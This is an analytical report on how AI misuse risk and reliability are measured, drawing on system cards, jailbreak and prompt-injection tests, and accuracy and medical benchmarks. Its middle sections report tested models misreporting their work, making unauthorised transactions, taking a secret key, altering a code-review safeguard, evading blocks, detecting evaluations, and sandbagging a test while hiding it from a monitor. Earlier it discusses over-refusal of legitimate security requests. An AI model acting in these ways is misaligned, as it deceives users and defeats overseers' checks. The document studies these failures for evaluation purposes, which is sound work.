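Many harmful projects require a series of steps, so a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole project. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of completing the task is then *p*¹⁰, which is 2.8% when *p* is 70% and 34.9% when *p* is 90%. If a person achieves 70% reliability per step with other tools and 90% with a model, the uplift is about 32 percentage points, and the person is about twelve times as likely to complete the task. A test of single steps would understate this, because it would show a gain of only 20 points.

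*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to work out how long a task a model can handle. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

The task length *H* at which a model succeeds 50% of the time is about 7 steps if the model is 90% reliable on each step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Improvements that look negligible in single-step tests can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

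Error correction changes these figures. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its failed steps before they do damage, the effective reliability of each step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

| Reliability per step | Success over ten steps without repair | Success if the agent repairs half of its failures |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 34.9% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 59.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 77.6% |
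| 99% | 90.4% | 95.1% |

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave agents chains of up to 20 dependent software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them separately. If success on each task were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7% of the full chains. This was partly because a model that could handle the early tasks in a chain could usually handle the later ones too. The grading also raised the completion rate, because it checked only the final result and the earlier results that later work depended on.

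Errors can also make later errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted errors into the record of its earlier work. It also reports that agents rarely caught their own mistakes, and it uses a simple model of long runs to conclude that getting through one depends mainly on detecting and repairing errors. More capable models aren't necessarily better at this without help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the most accurate model corrected 16.7%. Correction worked better with an outside check.

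Such checks are much easier in some fields than in others. A program that fails often produces an error message within seconds, so an agent can try again. A failure in a laboratory procedure may take days to show up and give no clue about its cause. Error correction therefore probably helps more with cyberattacks than with biological attacks.

### Why a filter can't separate attackers from defenders

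Suppose 1,000 people ask how a piece of malicious software stays hidden on a computer. Of these, 999 want to remove it and one wants to copy the technique. A filter that uses only the text has to treat them all the same way, so it must either refuse 999 defenders or help one attacker. Making the filter better at classifying text doesn't help, because the people differ only in what they will do with the answer.

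Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often language models refuse to help defenders. They took 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from an American competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. It reached 43.8% for requests about hardening a system against attack.

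The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had authorisation, and 11.6% of those in which they didn't. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests the claim itself caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues think the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers often make them falsely. The requests all came from defenders, so the experiment can't show how many attackers the refusals would have stopped. The models also predate OpenAI's use of safe completion in GPT-5, and newer ones may refuse less.

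Safe completion works when a general answer is enough for the honest user, but a defender may need exactly the detail that an attacker needs. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers estimate how much an answer would improve the user's defences. Even a request to carry out an attack may score well, since defenders attack their own systems to test them. This is a sensible way to choose which requests to answer, but an attacker and a defender who send the same request still get the same response. To treat them differently, a developer needs evidence from outside the prompt, such as a verified identity or the account's history.

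### Bottlenecks, defenders and downstream controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the 2024 analysis of marginal risk, go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that training models to refuse misuse will always be brittle because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. In a phishing attack, for instance, the attacker might ask for a summary of public profiles in one request and a persuasive email in another, with only the attacker's own software connecting the two. They accept that training reduces harmful output and slows casual attackers, but want the main defences to be elsewhere.

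Better models might do less damage than the ten-step calculation suggests, partly because of physical bottlenecks. OpenAI described information as only one "ingredient" of a weapon, along with materials and laboratory equipment that are often hard to obtain. Hands-on skill is another bottleneck. Suppose that one of the ten steps succeeds only 5% of the time, with or without a model. Raising the success rate of the other nine from 70% to 90% then increases the overall chance of success from 0.2% to 1.9%, an uplift of 1.7 points instead of 32.1.

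But success has become almost ten times as likely, which may matter more than the high failure rate when an attack could kill thousands. The difficult step may also become easier, since models can help people work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Trials in which novices do physical work could settle much of this dispute. The bottleneck is weakening if novices with a model complete more of the practical steps than those without one, and holding if they only produce better plans. The argument seems strongest for biological weapons and has little force for fraud, which needs no special materials.

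For cyberattacks, the main counter-argument is that defenders get the same abilities. They have better access to their own systems than attackers do and can search them for flaws first. In their follow-up essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point to automated tools that have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of defence.

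Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, however. The same essay concedes that attackers can use a new ability without the slow changes that organisations need to adopt it, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. It also notes that teenagers brought down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, before defences caught up. The 2024 finding of low marginal risk in searches for software flaws relied on the assumption that defenders would keep having better tools and would invest in using them. If organisations with small security budgets patch new flaws before attackers exploit them, even as models improve, that would support the optimists. Growing losses among those organisations would support the pessimists, whatever happened at large technology companies.

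Downstream controls work whether or not the attacker used a model. Email providers can block phishing messages, browsers can warn about malicious sites, and companies that make genetic material can screen their orders. Supplier checks, however, depend on the people who apply them. When OpenAI's tester tried to buy one of the chemicals that GPT-4 had found, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address. The package still reached the tester's home, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether the supplier had recognised a legitimate researcher or made a mistake.

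Some harms can be stopped at only a few points. Kapoor and colleagues considered technical solutions to fake intimate images hard or impossible, because the models already run on ordinary devices and people can share the images through encrypted or anonymous channels. They also warned that AI-generated images of child abuse might overwhelm the police. Researchers could test the general argument by measuring how much of the additional misuse existing controls stop. For example, the controls are working if models double the number of phishing emails but the number of victims stays level.

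The journalist Derek Thompson, whose objections Kapoor and Narayanan discuss in the follow-up, doubts that society can prepare in this way when new abilities surprise even the developers. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* also disputes that AI's gradual effects so far show it is like earlier technologies, but allows that Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. They reply that restricting the best models would gain only a few months, because open-weight models soon catch up, and that stronger defences help against threats from any source. They accept that even a short delay could give defenders time to prepare. The value of a delay depends on how quickly the weakest defenders can act. A hospital that needs a year to replace vulnerable software gets little protection from a three-month delay.

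## What developers' own tests show before release

Developers are the first to learn whether a new model makes fewer errors than the last one and how much more it could help an attacker. They publish the results in the model's system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026 and partly corrected later that month, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes some results that are worse than Astra's.

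### How a developer builds a safety test

OpenAI's main tests of harmful requests use conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. The company looked for cases that its existing models handled badly, because recent models had scored nearly full marks on an earlier, easier set. An answer or action fails if OpenAI's safety policies disallow it. The tests leave out the filters and monitors that protect the released product.

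Several of the card's other tests use an AI model as the grader, so the grader's mistakes affect the score. One test measured whether a monitoring model could spot actions that Astra took without permission. OpenAI reviewed the apparent misses by hand and found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader.

A *challenge set* is a group of prompts that a developer chooses because models fail on them. Such a set overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, and it can also exaggerate a new model's progress. Suppose two models each mishandle 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer builds a test from requests that the older model mishandled, the older model fails on all of them and the newer one on 10%, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, which use prompts from attacker models instructed to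 defeat earlier versions of GPT. The same effect may explain some of Astra's lead over Sol in other tests.

### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

A model could pass every test of harmful requests by refusing everything. OpenAI therefore plots the rate of safe completions on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures, and it was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. Improvement on both is better evidence than improvement on one, because a developer can always improve one by making the model more or less cautious. OpenAI still judges safety by its own policy, so an answer that the policy wrongly allows counts as safe.

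Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 are more mixed. The model rarely refused benign requests, but it gave harmless responses to single prompts slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also tested it as an agent on security tasks, without the released product's extra safeguards. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use tasks and refused malicious ones least often. A greater willingness to do security work in general would explain both results.

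Harm can also build up over a conversation in which each message looks acceptable, as Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper. The journalist Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the company argued single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. OpenAI's tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm use simulated users, who respond to what the model writes and try to draw it into unsafe answers. Astra did better than Sol on all three subjects and in all six categories of a test for users under 18, which OpenAI ran with its protections for teenagers switched on. The largest gains in that test were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

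### Health answers

HealthBench is a public test that awards points when an answer to a health question meets the criteria in a rubric. On HealthBench Professional, a version built around clinicians' needs, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 and Sol 60.5. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so on this version OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Sol's answers were about the same length, so the adjustment explains almost none of the gap between the two models.

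The gains on the other versions were smaller. Astra scored 58.3 on the original HealthBench, and Sol scored 57.0. On a harder selection, Astra scored 36.6 and Sol scored 33.1. On a fourth version, HealthBench Consensus, both scored 95.5. OpenAI thinks the original has nearly reached the point where the remaining differences between leading models are noise. It prefers the Professional version because gains there have better predicted gains on its other health tests.

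An answer can lose points for leaving out something useful, so a score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 35.3% of the answers were wrong or dangerous. A rise of 4.2 points could come entirely from fuller answers, with dangerous advice as common as before. The scores also depend on OpenAI running the test properly. The company revised Astra's scores on 22 September, 19 days after release, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

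### Errors per claim and errors per answer

To measure hallucinations, OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, removes identifying details and has the new model answer again. It records whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra did better than Sol on both measures, especially at settings that gave it little time to reason. The second measure is easier to improve, because a model that replaces the old mistake with a different one still passes.

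The first measure gives an error rate per answer. Other tests of accuracy give an error rate per claim, which is usually much lower for the same model. If each claim is wrong with probability *e*, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with *k* claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

If a model gets 1% of its claims wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with 30 claims contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A developer could describe the same model as 99% accurate or as making a mistake in about a quarter of such answers.

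| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% |

The share of answers containing an error also depends on their length. If a new model cuts its error rate per claim from 1% to 0.7% but writes answers with 60 claims instead of 30, the share of answers with an error rises from 26% to 34%, assuming errors are independent. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a question may get everything after that wrong. In the extreme case, one answer in 100 is entirely false and the rest are perfect, and the error rate is 1% by either measure. Converting one figure into the other therefore requires knowing how long the answers are and how the errors are distributed among them.

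The per-claim rate suits a reader who looks up a single fact, but someone who acts on the whole answer, such as a patient following a treatment plan, needs the per-answer rate. OpenAI's tests with simulated users raise the same problem because they measure the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, not the share of conversations without a violation. If each message independently had a 1% chance of violating the policy, about a quarter of conversations with 30 model messages would contain at least one violation, and a single violation may be enough to harm someone in a crisis.

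### False reports and unintended actions

An agent can also mislead its user about the work it has done. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, such as claiming to have run a check that they never ran. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, where the task needed a web search but the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower for both models.

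The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, though they did about as well on most tests of honest reporting.

To test for unintended actions, OpenAI placed the models in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which specifies when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. The released product includes this policy.

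| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

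Without the policy, a written instruction to ask first, Sol caused unintended outcomes about five and a half times as often as Astra. With it, the ratio was less than three, which is closer to what users gained, though the larger ratio is a better measure of what training changed. The policy removed more than half of Sol's failures but hardly any of Astra's, perhaps because Astra had already learned to ask in the easier cases. The remaining failures could still be costly, since Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of the runs in that category even with the policy.

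OpenAI built two further tests after it had finished training Astra, so the training could not have included them. In one, a second model had just blocked a command as unsafe. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the other, the agent met a barrier in its environment, such as a message denying it access to a file. Sol ignored the purpose of the restriction and looked for another way through in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes.

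The card's closest figure to a rate in ordinary use comes from replaying 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models. A monitoring model checked the runs for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs, or about 1 in 1,600, and 73 of Sol's. In one run, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that stopped unreviewed code from going live. Flags for minor faults, such as overstating success, were far more common, appearing on 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. OpenAI cautions that its engineers' tasks differ from its customers'.

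### Hostile prompts and hidden instructions

Tests of misuse have to account for attackers who try repeatedly. OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them from an attacker model not used in Astra's training. It also used attackers that adjusted their approach over several messages. In those tests a model passes only if it withholds harmful help in all *n* attempts, so the test gets harder as *n* grows. Astra resisted both kinds of attack better than Sol. Because some of the attackers were new to Astra, the result suggests that it learned more than a list of known tricks. Its successor, GPT-6.2, did not fully keep this advantage. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. In thezvi's judgment, this partly restored their resistance.

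In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, the share of queries in which models resisted hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, ran 1,810 attacks on agents that wrote code, used tools or controlled a computer. An attack succeeded within 15 attempts at a scenario 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. The version of Astra in this comparison had safeguards enabled, unlike the one in the jailbreak tests.

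The internal result looks much better than Gray Swan's partly because it counts single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 15 attempts would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan's figure is 8.5%, so its attacks must also have been harder to resist, or repeated attempts must have been more effective than independent ones.

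### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safety training and safeguards. Developers compare the results with *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger protections.

| Threshold | Ability | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal | Astra reached it |
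| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Giving novices meaningful help to create known severe threats | OpenAI treats Astra as having reached it |
| OpenAI: Critical, biology and chemistry | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process without human help | Astra did not reach it |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having this ability |
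| Anthropic: CB-2 | Helping to make new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Opus 5.5 did not reach it |

The cybersecurity finding is based partly on trials against real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections in a version that lacked some of them, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it took less than 12 hours to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

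Benchmarks gave less certain evidence. Astra got full marks on a public set of known flaws, but OpenAI suspects that it had memorized some of them. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another it had memorized. Astra still did much better than Sol on flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real products, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents in its own trials, which may explain part of the difference between its results and Irregular's.

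OpenAI was more cautious in assessing Astra's biological abilities. Four tests measured how well Astra could solve problems in laboratory work, and it passed OpenAI's thresholds on three. On one of those three, it answered only 63.3% of the questions correctly, below the threshold of 80%, but OpenAI raised the score to 90% by counting every refusal and partial answer as a success, since the model might have known the answer. This adjustment avoids mistaking refusal for ignorance, but it also raises the estimated ability of a model that refuses more. For the Critical level, OpenAI used a version of Astra without the usual refusals. It didn't reach the threshold on any of the four tests, although OpenAI calls those thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts.

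Anthropic's finding depends on what CB-2 means. The company changed its description of this threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and called the change a clarification in that model's card. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi criticizes the change as a weakening, arguing that the threshold used to cover significant help to attackers in general and now requires the ability to stand in for scarce, world-class experts.

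Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted of two forms of a model that Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limit its ability to replace a rare expert. This reasoning is reasonable under the newer definition, but it doesn't establish how much the model could help a team that already has such an expert.

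### Tests that the developer chooses

Two tests of whether Astra stays within set limits gave very different results. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and planted easier targets outside the permitted area. Sol attacked the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulated hard exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. No real system was at risk, and Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently outside one. Even so, Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's test would have poorly predicted its behavior in the institute's scenario. OpenAI includes the institute's findings in its card and warns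 that zero failures in a test don't establish reliability elsewhere.

The choice of tests also makes it hard to follow progress or compare companies. OpenAI retires tests that models have mastered and changes its policies and graders, so it advises against comparing most scores across its cards. A new model's scores can be fairly compared only with those of older models in the same table, and those may come from later versions of the older models than the ones OpenAI first released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update, added another test, MentalHealthBench. Anthropic uses its own tests and mostly compares Opus 5.5 with other Claude models.

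A common outside test would make results easier to compare. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan now publishes results for many companies' models and pays for the testing itself. In its prompt injection tests, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model. These figures are comparable with Astra's 8.5% only if Gray Swan used the same attacks and settings.

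### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a real user. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. After OpenAI removed the runs in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the comparison, but the filter would miss any runs in which Astra recognized a possible test without writing it down.

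Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found awareness of testing in 50.6% of runs of OpenAI's Astra at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the model's best result yet on the company's broadest test of behaviour. But according to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic also acknowledged that the model often suspects it is being evaluated, which makes its behaviour in real situations harder to predict.

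Capability tests have a related weakness, since a model could fail them on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra did not conceal its reasoning in this test when it merely knew about the monitor, so the result shows that it can hide deliberate errors, not that it tends to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Because a model can fail on purpose at tasks it is able to do, low scores are weaker evidence than successes. Astra's working attacks on current software therefore support the conclusion that it reached the Critical level in cybersecurity more firmly than low test scores support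 the conclusion that Astra and Opus 5.5 fall short of the higher biological thresholds.

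## Outside tests of accuracy, health advice and code

Outside testers can ask rival developers' models the same questions, and have less reason to favour any of them. Most test the commercial version, so their results reflect the developer's filters and instructions as well as the model's training.

### Factual questions with a penalty for guessing

Kalai and colleagues recommended that benchmarks penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built a test that does so. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields from law and health to software engineering. An agent based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. One question concerns the heating value of coal coke. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu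 per short ton, "25" counts as partially correct, and 28.0 is wrong. The testers give the models no search tool and tell them that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers in the original study.

The main result is a net score:

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*n*

Here *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number of questions. Partial answers and abstentions earn nothing. Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered incorrectly, rather than partially or not at all. A model that gets 90% of questions right and 8% wrong has a hallucination rate of 80%.

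When the test appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude Opus 4.1 was slightly less accurate but had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score for refusing every question. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a higher net score than GPT-5 because it made far fewer wrong guesses.

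The same thing happened in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but third on net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. BB.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86%, against 36% for Opus 4.7. By November, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score. Some figures in the table are calculated from the published ones.

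| Model | Date of results | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 54 |

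The two rankings sometimes agree. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led on both measures after its release, with a net score of 13. The best net score rose to 33 in April 2026. It reached 44 in September, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked GPT-6 Astra first, and 54 by November. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The rise from 44 to 54 therefore probably understates the progress.

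Models can make fewer errors by answering more questions correctly or by guessing less, and greater capability seems to help mainly with the first. GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 only because it gave more right ones. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer 86% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1, but it gave wrong answers only about a quarter as often. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

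The trend comes from a single company's leaderboard. The questions are in English, closed-book and hard by design, so a wrong-answer rate of 5% on this test does not mean a model is wrong 5% of the time in ordinary use. But the test may influence how developers train their models. According to the writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on it now makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. Developers that want to rank high on that index therefore have at least some reason to teach their models to abstain.

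### Answers about the news

Assistants that search the web can look up facts missing from their training data, but they can also misread or misattribute the results. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes an audit of such errors by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two public media organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

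The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. The Sofia Globe reports that 20% of answers had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. This figure is the closest to the error rate that factual benchmarks measure. When minor faults are included, 81% of answers had a problem, as ASIS International reports.

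Gemini accounted for much of the total, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The judges worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were using. Because publishers have an interest in correct attribution, the judges may have been stricter about sourcing than an ordinary reader would be, though readers also need the right source to check a claim.

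A smaller BBC audit earlier in 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers to the broadcaster's questions, compared with 37% in the later study. That is a fall of more than a quarter within a year, but it is based on two rounds of testing and one broadcaster. Both rounds predate the 2026 models, so they don't show whether the improvement continued.

### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

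HealthBench combines dangerous advice and omissions in a single score. The two faults need different remedies, because making a model more cautious can cause it to omit more. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026) counts them separately.

The team started from questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists about real patients, and altered the details to hide the patients' identities. They chose 100 cases in ten specialties and listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as a harm of commission. Actions rated 4 to 6 are too uncertain to count as either. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the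 most extreme rating.

The models wrote free-text advice, and an AI grader compared it with the list of actions. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent general and medical models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

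In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with the next infusion, more slowly and with drugs to dampen the reaction. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist.

Taking none of the recommended actions would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than following any model's advice. A patient who can't see a specialist might therefore be better off with a flawed model than with nothing, at least in cases like these. The omission figures also need some discounting, because the grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might add without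 prompting, though a patient alone probably wouldn't.

*IatroBench* (2026) used different scenarios and reached a similar result. It gave each of six models separate scores for omission and commission, with higher scores meaning more harm.

| Model | Omission harm | Commission harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

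GPT-5.2 gave less harmful advice than Mistral Large but left out more that mattered. A test that counted only harmful recommendations would have ranked it as the safest of these four. This fits the worry that safety training replaces harmful advice with omissions, but Llama 4 did badly on both, so caution can't be the only cause of omissions. Claude Opus assigned the main scores, including those for its own answers. In the researchers' preregistered analysis, the result held for five of the six models and narrowly missed statistical significance for GPT-5.2.

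Neither study measures how fast harmful medical advice is declining. The differences between systems in NOHARM show that large reductions are possible. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, ahead of the leading general models, but their access to medical sources may matter as much as the underlying model's ability. Every system also did worse when physicians added case details that should not have changed the advice.

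### Triage by a consumer chatbot

The doctors who wrote the Stanford questions had already decided that their patients needed a specialist's opinion. But people who describe their own symptoms to a chatbot often need to know whether to go to hospital now. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for these users, in January 2026. The following month, a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of ChatGPT Health's triage advice in *Nature Medicine*.

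According to TechBriefly (2026), the researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies, and three physicians used published guidelines to decide how urgent each one was. The team then ran every scenario under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, for 960 interactions in total.

ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke but did worse when the danger was less obvious. In one scenario, its explanation described the signs of early respiratory failure, yet it advised the patient to wait (Digital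 Health Insights, 2026). The model evidently could identify the warning signs but didn't base its advice on them, an error that a test of medical facts would miss.

The chatbot also sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor. Making it more cautious would therefore reduce missed emergencies but add unnecessary visits. To reduce both, it would have to become better at telling urgent cases from non-urgent ones.

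The 52% is a share of constructed emergencies, so it doesn't mean that half of real users with an emergency get bad advice. The effective sample is also smaller than 960, because each scenario appears 16 times and a chatbot that misjudges one scenario may get all 16 versions wrong. A real user might also add symptoms or ask again, which could make the answer better or worse.

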